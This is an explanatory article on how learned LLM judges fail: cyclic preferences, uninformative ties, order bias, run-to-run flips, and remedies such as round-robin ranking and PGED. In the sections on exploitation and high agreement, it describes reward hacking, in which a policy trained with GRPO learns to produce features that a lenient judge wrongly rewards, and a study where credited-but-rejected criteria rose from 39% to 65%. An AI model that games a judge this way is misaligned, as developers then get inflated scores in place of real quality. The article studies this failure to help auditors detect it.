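# How learned judges fail: cyclic preferences, uninformative ties, and gaming of verifiers and critics

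## What a learned judge does and three ways it fails

A learned judge is a trained model that scores, compares or accepts the outputs of another model. It is nearly always a large language model (LLM) working from a prompt that describes a good answer. Learned judges are needed for questions that no simple program can mark. A string comparison can check the answer to a sum, but it cannot distinguish a good explanation of inflation from a bad one, and human graders are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested LLM judges on chatbot answers. GPT-4's choices agreed with people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

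Evaluators use learned judges to rank systems. Developers use them to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model, called the policy, produces answers and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

### Forms of judge

The simplest kind of judge scores one answer at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt, in which the judge receives a question and a response, writes out some reasoning, and ends with a whole number from 1 to 10. Each answer needs only one call to the judge, but Zheng and colleagues warn that scores can miss small differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes.

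A pairwise judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In an example from the same paper, a user asks how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. GPT-4 picks the assistant that gives three distinct effects (on interest rates, inflation and jobs) over the one that repeats itself about the money supply.

A verifier accepts or rejects a single answer, often by checking it against a reference answer. A program that compares strings may reject a policy's answer of 0.5 if the answer key has 1/2. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point this out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors. A language model can recognize that the two are equal. Zheng and colleagues found that a reference solution helped GPT-4 avoid accepting wrong answers. On ten maths questions, each tried in two orders, it called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials with the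 ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 when it also had a reference solution.

A rubric breaks quality into weighted yes/no criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question. In one version of their method, the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. For example, a small rubric with their weights might contain "names the correct drug" (essential, 1.0), "mentions the main side effect" (important, 0.7) and "avoids misinformation" (a pitfall, 0.9). An answer that leaves out only the side effect earns 1.9 / 2.6, or 0.73.

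A critic writes its assessment in words, with or without a verdict. In the Federal Reserve example, GPT-4 wrote that the losing answer was repetitive and had too few clear examples. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found it more useful for training when the judge gave its verdict before its critique rather than after. This order gave the best average result in 12 of 16 settings. They tentatively suggest that when a weak judge writes the critique first, errors in the critique lead to a wrong verdict.

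Finally, a model can judge itself. In one method, the policy answers a question many times and each answer is graded against the majority answer. This can work, at least at first, even when most majority answers are wrong. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training but 92% of the rewards were correct, because a wrong answer seldom matches a wrong majority and so is still marked wrong.

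### From verdicts to rankings

The usual way to rank models with a pairwise judge is to compare each one with a fixed baseline model and report a win rate. The common convention, which *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) follows, counts a tie as half a win, so a new model that wins on 55 of 100 prompts, ties on 10 and loses on 35 has a win rate of 60%.

With results for many different pairs, evaluators can instead fit the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every competitor one number for its strength. If models A and B have strengths a and b, then

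P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal strengths give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1.1 in strength gives 75%. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded results most probable. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Chatbot Arena* with about 240,000 votes from website visitors who chose between two anonymous models' answers. The same method works on a learned judge's verdicts.

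The formula assumes that all strengths lie on a single scale. If A leads B by 1.1 and B leads C by 1.1, then A leads C by 2.2 and must beat C 90% of the time. No choice of strengths can make A likely to beat B, B likely to beat C, and C likely to beat A.

### From verdicts to rewards

In training, the most common recipe for reasoning models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, the judge gives each a reward, and the algorithm works out how each answer compares with its group:

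advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If the judge accepts only the first of four answers, which is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The accepted answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and the others get −0.58 each. If the judge also accepts the second answer, which is wrong, the rewards become 1, 1, 0, 0, and the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Both accepted answers then get an advantage of 1, so training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the correct one, whose advantage has fallen from 1.73.

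The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages larger when nearly all the answers in a group get the same reward. If the judge accepts only one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65. So when the judge mistakenly accepts one answer to a hard prompt and rejects the rest, training reinforces that answer especially strongly.

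If all the rewards in a group are equal, each equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the size of a prompt's update scales with the standard deviation of the group's rewards. An evenly split group therefore produces the largest update, and a unanimous group produces none. Unanimous groups are common even when the grading is correct. On a collection of 215,608 maths problems, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight.

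### Wrong verdicts and the proxy reward

A judge produces a false positive when it accepts a bad answer and a false negative when it rejects a good one. The checker that rejects 0.5 produces a false negative, and the LLM judges in Gupta and Joshi's survey that approved a response consisting of a single colon produced false positives. Which answers count as bad depends on the designer's aim. If the aim is sound reasoning, accepting a correct final answer that rests on faulty steps is also a false positive.

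GRPO trains the policy to increase the proxy reward, which is the reward the training judge gives, and has no direct access to the quality the designer intended. To estimate how far the proxy has drifted from that quality, researchers use a reference panel of stronger or independent judges that play no part in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used three leading models from different companies. This panel matched human graders about as well as human graders match each other, which makes it a better measure than the training judge, but its members are also learned judges and can still be wrong.

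### Contradiction, silence and exploitation

A judge is inconsistent when no single ordering fits all its verdicts. The clearest case is a cycle, in which it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found cycles and related inconsistencies with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, on roughly 4 to 8% of prompts depending on the models they compared. A cycle leaves a leaderboard with no defensible order. With B as the baseline, A ranks above C because A beats B and C loses to B, but the judge picks C when it compares A and C directly. Using A or C as the baseline creates the same kind of conflict.

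A judge can also fail by calling every comparison a tie, abstaining, or passing every answer. Such a judge lacks resolution, the ability to tell apart answers that differ in quality. In the extreme case, called verdict collapse, it gives nearly the same verdict whatever it is shown. Some ties are correct because the answers are equally good, so the number of ties alone is weak evidence of failure. Ties between answers of different quality, however, pull win rates towards 50% and remove signal from training groups. Zhang and colleagues give the example of eight answers with rewards of 0.8 (six times), 0.6 and 0. Of the 28 possible pairs, 15 are tied, and the rewards provide no basis for favouring any of the six top answers over another, however much they differ.

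Exploitation requires a policy in training. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts answers that open with a certain phrase, and the policy happens to write one. That answer gets a positive advantage, so the phrase appears more often in the next round, more answers receive the undeserved reward, and the proxy reward rises. Once every answer in a group opens with the phrase and the judge accepts them all, the advantages are zero and the reward does not push the policy away from the phrase. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether errors can be exploited matters more than the raw error rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, but an exploitable error (a false positive triggered by something the policy can learn to produce) can stall or wreck a training run even if it is rare at the start.

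### Why high agreement can hide all three

The standard evidence for a judge is its average agreement with people, and 80% sounds reassuring. It is compatible with a great deal of contradiction. Agreement is a property of single comparisons, and a cycle only shows up across three of them. Imagine a test with three answers per prompt and a human grader who orders them consistently. A judge that goes round in a cycle can still match the human on two of the three pairs. It could therefore cycle on 60% of the prompts, match the human perfectly on the rest, and report 80% agreement. Real judges do much better than that, but the agreement figure is not how one would know. GPT-4, with its agreement of over 80%, gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time when Zheng and colleagues swapped the positions of two very similar answers. (Some of those answers were so alike that people could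 not separate them either.)

Easy cases can hide a judge's failure to tell answers apart. If 85% of the answers in a test set are good, a judge that accepts everything scores 85%. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) told judges ever more strictly to ignore citations and other presentation. The judges began to call ties between answers that human annotators had confirmed differed in quality, yet they still picked a correct answer over a wrong one at least 93% of the time. Accuracy can also be misleading about which judge will train the better policy. When Zhang and colleagues replaced true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, which produced fewer ties, one of their judges became less accurate in all four settings but trained the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by small margins.

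An average also mixes items that people find clear with items they dispute. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined judges of software engineering work, including one that graded the short messages programmers attach to code changes. On 45 to 50% of those messages, depending on the criterion, the six human raters were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Across three benchmarks, the judges that earlier studies reported as best all scored below a human baseline, which compares each rater with the pooled ratings of the others.

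Exploitation is the hardest of the three failures to detect from an agreement figure, because the figure comes from answers that nobody has yet optimised to score well with the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against their panel before training and found 82.9% agreement on medical criteria. Of all its verdicts, 10.3% credited a criterion that the panel rejected and 6.8% did the opposite. They then trained a policy on its verdicts. Among the criteria for which the policy newly gained credit, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The direction of a judge's errors is a warning sign, because lenient errors are the ones a policy can exploit, but it is lost in a plain average. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared GPT-5.5's verdicts on 50 answers with a clinician's and found 16 lenient errors and one strict one.

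### What an auditor asks, and in what order

It is best for an auditor to test the judge's consistency first, because this needs few resources and no human labels. The auditor repeats the same call, swaps the order of the answers, and compares three answers in all their pairings. Passing these tests proves little, since a judge that always declares a tie is perfectly consistent. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites two small judges whose results were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with human ratings.

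So the auditor next tests whether the judge can tell better answers from worse ones. This requires pairs of answers that people have confirmed differ in quality, including both close and obvious cases. It also requires some pairs of equal quality, to catch a judge that reports differences where there are none.

The last test is whether the judge stays reliable when a policy is optimised against it. This test requires the most resources, since it takes a training run and a reference panel to score the policy's answers as they change. Developers who plan to use the judge as a reward can't skip it, but evaluators who only rank finished systems can, provided nobody has trained those systems on the judge's verdicts.

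## Testing a judge for cyclic preferences

The test starts with at least three answers to one prompt, the minimum for a cycle. The auditor has the judge compare every pair several times in each order, then checks each set of three answers (a triple) for a cycle, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Eight answers make 28 pairs and 56 triples. With five calls per pair in each order, the test takes 280 calls per prompt.

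The auditor needs to show each pair of answers in both orders, because a judge that ignores what the answers say can still produce a ranking with no cycles. Suppose a judge always picks the answer it sees first, and the auditor always shows the answers in alphabetical order. Then A beats B, A beats C and B beats C.

There is a shortcut for the counting. In a triple with no ties and no cycle, exactly one answer beats the other two. An answer with w wins therefore comes top in w(w − 1)/2 triples, and the triples left over are cyclic:

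cyclic triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all n answers

If a judge compares every pair of five answers and they win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, one answer beats both others in 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 of the 10 triples, so the remaining two are cyclic. Kendall and Smith devised this count, and *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that rank homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. If there are too many pairs to compare, an auditor can sample pairs at random and use only the triples whose three pairs were all sampled. The estimate is unbiased but inefficient, since sampling half the pairs completes only an eighth of the triples.

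### A hard measure and a soft one

The share of triples with contradictory preferences is a hard measure, because each triple either counts or does not. Xu and colleagues add a soft measure of how far the judge's preferences are from those a single quality scale would produce.

Suppose that over many calls a judge picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 65% of the time, and A over C only 40% of the time. By majority, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the hard measure records a cycle.

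The soft measure uses the Bradley-Terry formula, under which odds multiply along a chain. A's odds against B are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and B's odds against C are 1.86. A's odds against C should therefore be 4.33, a win rate of 81%, but the judge preferred A 40% of the time. The same calculation from the other pairs predicts 26% for A over B (observed: 70%) and 22% for B over C (observed: 65%). Xu and colleagues convert each gap between predicted and observed rates into a Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 when they match and, with natural logarithms, 0.69 when they do not overlap. The three divergences here average 0.096.

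If A's rate against C rises from 40% to 55%, the cycle disappears and the hard measure detects no problem, although a single scale still implies a rate of 81%. The soft measure only halves, to 0.045. But it assumes the exact Bradley-Terry curve, so a judge with a good ranking will also score above zero if its noise has some other shape.

### What a coin-flip judge would score

Without ties, the three comparisons in a triple can come out in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, and two of the eight are cycles, one in each direction. A judge that flips a coin therefore makes 25% of triples cyclic on average. That is close to the maximum for a large set of answers. With 80 answers, for example, no pattern of verdicts can make more than 26% of triples cyclic. A judge that makes 10% of triples cyclic produces 40% as many cycles as coin-flipping would.

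Allowing ties changes the baseline rate of contradictions. When each comparison can end in a win, tie or loss, the three comparisons among three answers have 27 possible outcomes. Thirteen of these fit a ranking in which answers may share a place, and the other 14 are contradictory. A judge that picks among the three verdicts at random would therefore contradict itself on 52% of triples, though only two of the 14 contradictory outcomes are true cycles. Readers need to know how a paper handled ties before they can interpret the rate it reports.

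### How often judges contradict themselves

Xu and colleagues used the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of varied instructions, and four trios of models, some far apart in ability and some close. Both GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compared the answers twice in each order, at temperature 0 (meant to remove randomness from the output). The researchers averaged the four results and treated an average from 47.5% to 52.5% as a tie. They also repeated the count without this tie band, which leaves only true cycles.

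| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, any contradiction | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, any contradiction | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (both gaps wide) | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (second gap narrow) | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (first gap narrow) | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
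| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (both gaps narrow) | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself most when all three models were close. Most of the contradictions run through ties, though, and true cycles never reach 3%.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's low cycle rate does not show that it judges well. On more than 96% of prompts, at least one of its verdicts depended on the order of the answers, and averaging the two orders pushed its preferences towards 50% and into the tie band. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a bias towards long answers, then determined which side of 50% each preference fell on. A fixed bias produces a consistent ranking, so counting cycles does not detect it.

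The contradictions on single prompts mostly canceled out in the overall win rates. When GPT-4-Turbo compared 20 models in every pairing, with both orders averaged, these win rates contained no cycle. Milder inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's overall, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. When the researchers instead used one call per pair in a random order, the overall win rates did contain a cycle, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

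Both of these judges date from 2023. Studies published in 2026 use later judges, though few of those judges are current. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) took 30 articles, each summarized by eight systems. Four judges compared every pair of summaries of the same article on four criteria, with no ties allowed. On average, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cyclic, depending on the judge and the criterion, but between 33% and 67% of articles had at least one cycle.

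The two ranges are compatible because each article has 56 triples, any of which can be cyclic. On fluency, 3.3% of Llama-3.1-70B's triples were cyclic. If cycles had occurred independently, an article would have had none with probability 0.967⁵⁶, or 15%, so 85% of articles would have had at least one. The actual share was 67%. On coherence, 4.1% of Mistral Small 3.1's triples were cyclic. Independence would have put the share of articles with a cycle at 90%, but it was 50%.

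The shortfall means that the cycles are concentrated in certain articles. Mistral's rate works out to about 69 cyclic triples over the 30 articles, and 17 of them came from a single article, more than the 14 that a coin-flip judge would average there. Some clustering is automatic, because one verdict can create several cycles. In a ranking of eight answers, reversing the verdict between first and last makes six triples cyclic, although reversing one between neighbours makes none. The share of prompts with at least one cycle also rises with the number of answers per prompt, so it is only comparable between tests with the same number of answers per prompt.

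The judge compared each pair three times in this experiment. Three comparisons cannot be split evenly between the two orders, so some order bias may remain in the verdicts. That bias could have hidden cycles as well as caused them.

Other studies count different things:

- In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a set of replications in political science, a model called JEV compared 80 responses in every pairing. Of 82,160 triples, 639 were cyclic, or 0.8%.
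- *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, gives violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. It sets aside triples in which one answer has already beaten both others, since these cannot become cyclic, and the smaller denominator raises the rates.
- Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, count sets of four or five answers that contain any contradiction, including those through ties. GPT-4o had one in 11.7% of sets of four and 24.3% of sets of five. A set of four holds four triples and a set of five holds ten, so if contradictions were independent, both figures would correspond to about 3% of triples.
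- Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of answers that lie somewhere on a loop of preferences. One reversed verdict between the best and worst of eight answers would put all eight on a loop, for a score of 100%, while making only 11% of triples cyclic.

Cycle counts can indicate the quality of a ranking. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, had GPT-5 and a smaller open judge, M-Prometheus-14B, compare 20 models on 80 questions, each worded five ways. With both judges, the questions that produced more cycles also produced rankings further from the one that human voters gave. This is a correlation, and hard questions may cause both. An auditor without human labels can still use cycle counts to decide which questions to check first.

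### Random flips between runs

The simplest cause of a cycle is that the judge gives different verdicts on different calls. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) made 50 calls for each of 29 pairs of answers with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority, but the rate was 2.9% on 14 of the pairs and 23.6% on the other 15. The pairs were deliberately close. The order of the answers varied at random between calls, so these flips mix order bias with pure randomness.

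Such flips would create cycles at a predictable rate. Suppose a judge usually ranks A above B above C, but each verdict flips independently with probability f. A cycle forms if only the verdict on A and C flips, with probability f(1 − f)², or if only the other two verdicts flip, with probability f²(1 − f). The total is f(1 − f), which is 25% for a coin-flip judge and 11.8% at Yagubyan's average flip rate. In practice, A and C are further apart, so the verdict on them flips less often. With flip rates of 20% between neighbours and 2% between A and C, the cycle rate is 5.2%. Noise alone can therefore produce cycle rates as high as most of those above when the judge makes one call per pair.

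Setting the temperature to 0 reduces flips but does not eliminate them. In Yagubyan's test, it cut the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Pinned and Still Unstable* covers newer judges, each run ten times on identical inputs at temperature 0. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 0.13% of verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 5 to 10%. On the items where Gemini's verdict changed at all, it flipped about 40% of the time, so those verdicts were close to random. The flips probably come from how cloud services batch requests and round numbers, although the study did not isolate the cause.

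### Order bias

A judge that favours the first answer it sees can also produce cycles among equally good answers. If it sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, it will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A. Xu and colleagues looked at how contradictions and order bias overlap. In their closest trio, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdicts on all three pairs when the order was swapped on 217 of the 805 prompts. Only one of the 68 contradictions was among those 217. The researchers argue that order bias cannot be the only cause, because some contradictions occur without it, but this trio provides only that one example.

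The overlap does not prove that order bias caused the other 67, either, since close answers make both problems more likely. Better evidence is that averaging both orders, instead of picking one at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions by 17 to 44%.

A judge can show less order bias and still contradict itself more often. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to reason before deciding, prompts free of order effects rose from 217 to 301, but prompts with contradictions also rose, from 68 to 153. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small reasoning model, which contradicted itself on 45% of sets of four answers, compared with 20% for the ordinary Llama model of the same size. They suspect that training on mathematics weakened its ability to judge. Neither result is strong evidence about current reasoning models, but both give an auditor reason not to assume that reasoning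 makes a judge more consistent.

A judge's confidence shows where the order of the texts matters. In *JEV versus LLMs*, swapping the two texts changed the winner in 37% of the pairs where JEV gave its choice a probability below 50% (possible when a tie is an option). Swapping changed the winner in none of the 12,103 pairs where that probability was above 95%. An auditor who can read the judge's probabilities can use the repeat calls on the uncertain pairs.

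### Several criteria at once

A judge can go round in a cycle with no noise and no order bias at all. Suppose it ranks three answers on three criteria and prefers whichever answer wins on more of them:

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. The judge picks each winner by two criteria to one and would repeat the verdict on every call. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with criteria in place of voters.

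If the judge instead scored each answer on each criterion and added up the scores, no cycle could arise, because totals always have an order. Telling the judge what to look for helps less. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo a checklist for each prompt, the number of prompts with contradictions fell only from 68 to 64.

### Ties and coarse scores

A sensible judge can call A and B equal, call B and C equal, and then pick C over A, though Xu et al. and Wang et al. both count this as a contradiction. Suppose the true qualities of A, B and C are 7.0, 7.4 and 7.8, and the judge notices only differences larger than 0.5. It declares A and B tied, and B and C tied, because each pair differs by 0.4, but it correctly picks C over A because they differ by 0.8.

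An indifference threshold of 0.5 cannot explain a tie between A and C when A beats B and B beats C. Both gaps exceed 0.5, so A leads C by more than 1.0 and the judge should prefer A. Of the 14 contradictory patterns, the threshold can explain the six with two ties, but the six with one tie and the two cycles are real inconsistencies. An auditor should report the three groups separately.

Many ties come from the evaluation procedure rather than the judge. In their baseline, Wang and colleagues follow the common practice of asking the judge for a verdict with the answers in both orders and recording a tie if the two verdicts disagree. Such a tie may mean that the answers are equally good or that order bias decided both verdicts.

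If a judge scores each answer once, the scores cannot form a cycle, but they can conflict with the judge's direct comparisons. Wang and colleagues counted a conflict when the higher-scoring answer did not win the comparison, or when two answers had equal scores but one clearly won. With Llama-3.1-70B and a five-point scale, 23.3% of pairs were in conflict.

They attribute the conflicts to whole-number scores, which discard information. Suppose that for one answer the judge puts 90% probability on a score of 4 and 10% on 3, and for another it puts 55% on 4 and 45% on 5. Both receive a 4, but their weighted averages are 3.9 and 4.45. Their method, TrustJudge, asks for a score out of 100 and uses the weighted average, which reduced conflicts to 14.9%. For comparisons, it adds the judge's probabilities across both presentation orders instead of declaring a tie when the orders disagree. Contradictions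 in sets of five answers fell from 15.2% to 4.4%.

Some of that improvement follows from how contradictions are defined. Wang and colleagues report that most of them involved ties, so a method that declares fewer ties will have fewer contradictions whether or not its verdicts are better. Agreement with human-checked verdicts rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%. Even this measure favours breaking ties, because a tie counts as wrong wherever people chose a winner, while a coin flip on those pairs would be right half the time.

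Mixing scores with comparisons can create true cycles. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, M-Prometheus compares each pair of responses in both orders, and if the verdicts disagree, the response with the higher separate score wins. A can then beat B and B can beat C by comparison, while C beats A on scores.

### Separating noise from stable cycles

Repeating each comparison and taking the majority verdict reduces the cycles that come from noise. If a verdict flips on 20% of calls, the majority of 11 calls flips only 1.2% of the time, and by the formula above the cycle rate drops from 16% to 1.2%. The gain is small when two answers are nearly equal. If the verdict flips on 45% of calls, 11 calls reduce the cycle rate only from 25% to 23%. In Yagubyan's data, 11 calls were enough, on average, to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability, but on the harder questions even 50 calls were not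 enough. When repeated calls don't settle a pair, it is better to record it as undecided than to force it into a ranking.

Repeating the comparisons does not remove a cycle from a judge that combines criteria by majority, since it gives the same three verdicts every time. Pokharel and colleagues therefore insist on measuring consistency within a run separately from stability between runs. A judge with a fixed cycle is perfectly stable but inconsistent. Stability also has to be measured, because a judge that produces a new random ranking on each run never has a cycle, yet its rankings are worthless. In their tests of three model families, Llama had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least from run to run.

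In an intermediate case, the judge in the example above applies one of its three criteria on each call, chosen at random. Then A beats B on two calls in three, B beats C on two in three, and C beats A on two in three. The verdicts look noisy from call to call, but more calls give stronger evidence of the cycle.

With repeated calls, the natural definition of consistency is weak stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) gives a formal test for this. The strong version requires the rate at which A beats C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two rates. The earlier triple with rates of 70%, 65% and 55% meets the weak condition but not the strong one. JEV met the weak condition in 98% of triples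 and the strong one in 80%, so it was more reliable about which text was better than about how much better.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) used the strong condition to test whether noise around a single ranking could explain the inconsistencies of seven open-weight models. The models compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, in both orders and four wordings. The test ruled out a single ranking with independent noise in nearly all cases, and the inconsistencies remained significant when the researchers held wording and order fixed. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

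Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several rankings, each internally consistent, much like the judge that picks a criterion at random. A statistical model built on this idea often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did, though one ranking was enough for Gemma 3 12B on three of the four tasks. The study shows that repeated calls need not converge on one ranking. But a model can fail the strong condition without having a cycle, and none of the four tasks involved grading a model's answers, so the study does not establish how often a working judge has stable cycles.

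Thirty prompts with eight answers each give 1,680 triples, and some will look cyclic by luck. An auditor can check whether the cycles are consistent by splitting the judge's calls in half, finding the cyclic triples in one half, and checking whether the same triples are cyclic in the other.

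## Ranking and training when preferences cycle

If a single scale explained all of a judge's preferences, a leaderboard would rank the models in the same order whichever baseline it used. Xu and colleagues tested this by using each of their 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 lists, and two lists matched on 61% of the ranks on average. These figures somewhat exaggerate the disorder, because one model that climbs four places pushes four others down one place each. The overall win rates contained no cycle, so milder inconsistencies were enough to reorder the models.

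Cycles do more harm in a knockout tournament, which needs few comparisons to pick the best of several answers. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The answer that sits out the first match will always win. If A and B meet first, A wins and then loses to C. If B and C meet first, B wins and then loses to A. If A and C meet first, C wins and then loses to B.

No set of scores can reproduce a cycle. If the higher score always won, the cycle would require s(A) > s(B), s(B) > s(C) and s(C) > s(A). The first two give s(A) > s(C), which contradicts the third.

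The Bradley-Terry model still produces scores from cyclic data. In a full round-robin, the best-fitting strengths make each answer's expected number of wins equal its actual number. In a perfect three-way cycle, each answer wins one of its two comparisons, so the fitted strengths are equal. The model then gives each answer a 50% chance of beating either of the others, as it would if the judge had called three ties.

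A cycle can remove the training signal. Suppose a developer rewards each answer in a GRPO group by the share of the other answers it beats. If the group is three answers in a cycle, each beats one of the other two and gets 0.5, so all their advantages are zero.

### Tournaments and ties

Xu and colleagues' remedy is a round-robin, which has the judge compare every pair of models and then ranks them by Bradley-Terry strengths fitted to the results. AlpacaEval's usual ranking, which uses one baseline, had a rank correlation of 95.0% with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena, and the round-robin had 96.4%. Kendall's measure, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so the round-robin reduced misordered pairs from 17 to 13.

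Both of those rankings include a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. Without it, the fixed baseline misorders 35 pairs and the round-robin misorders 30. Correcting for length therefore improved the ranking much more than the round-robin did.

The round-robin tournament also requires many more comparisons. Ranking 20 models takes 190 match-ups, compared with 19 when using a baseline. Over AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, that is about 153,000 pairs of answers, not counting repeats or swaps of order. Xu and colleagues propose SWIM, which needs fewer match-ups and is modeled on Swiss-system chess tournaments. After each match-up, it re-estimates the new model's strength and picks the next opponent from models of similar strength. Adding a twentieth model takes five match-ups instead of 19. SWIM matched the human ranking almost as well as the full round-robin did, although the researchers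 compared the two only without the length correction.

Bradley-Terry gives the same ranking as average win rate when every model meets every other equally often. The improvement over a fixed baseline therefore comes from the variety of opponents, not the formula. The formula is useful when models have faced different opponents, as in SWIM.

Bradley-Terry has no place for ties except as half-wins. The Davidson model, which Huang and colleagues used as a check on their main results, adds a parameter ν for how common ties are. If A and B have strengths a and b, then

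P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + ν·e^((a+b)/2))

P(tie) = ν·e^((a+b)/2) / (e^a + e^b + ν·e^((a+b)/2))

With ν = 0.5, equal models tie 20% of the time. If A leads by 1.1, ties fall to 18%, and A wins three quarters of the comparisons that have a winner, just as under Bradley-Terry. Fitting the model needs no extra calls to the judge. It still assumes a single scale, so it gives equal strengths to three answers in a perfect cycle. The fitted ν is zero for the cycle but grows without limit for three real ties, so an evaluator can use ν to tell the two cases apart even though the ranking is the same.

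### Combining several judges

Another approach is to pool several judges and then delete the verdicts that cause cycles. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, treat verdicts as a graph, with an arrow from each preferred answer to the answer it beat. Their method has the name PGED in the published version, *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2026). It works in three steps:

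1. Add up the judges' preferences, so that each arrow's weight is the net support for one answer over the other.
2. Delete the arrows with the smallest total weight that will break every cycle.
3. Rank each answer by how many others can be reached from it by following the arrows.

If A leads B by 3, B leads C by 2, and C leads A by 1, the method deletes the arrow from C to A and ranks them A, B, C. If all three leads are equal, the data give no reason to delete one arrow over another. Finding the set of deletions with the smallest total lead is impractical for large graphs, so the researchers use an approximation.

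The test of PGED used ten answers per question, written by Qwen2-72B, across five benchmarks. With Qwen2-72B as the only judge, the selected answers scored 53.07 on average. Answers selected by three much smaller judges scored 56.05 with PGED, but they had already scored 54.87 before cycles were deleted. Deleting cycles from Qwen2-72B's own verdicts raised its score to 55.02, so the step also helps a single judge. The method requires many comparisons, since ten answers make 45 pairs and three judges must make at least 135 comparisons per question.

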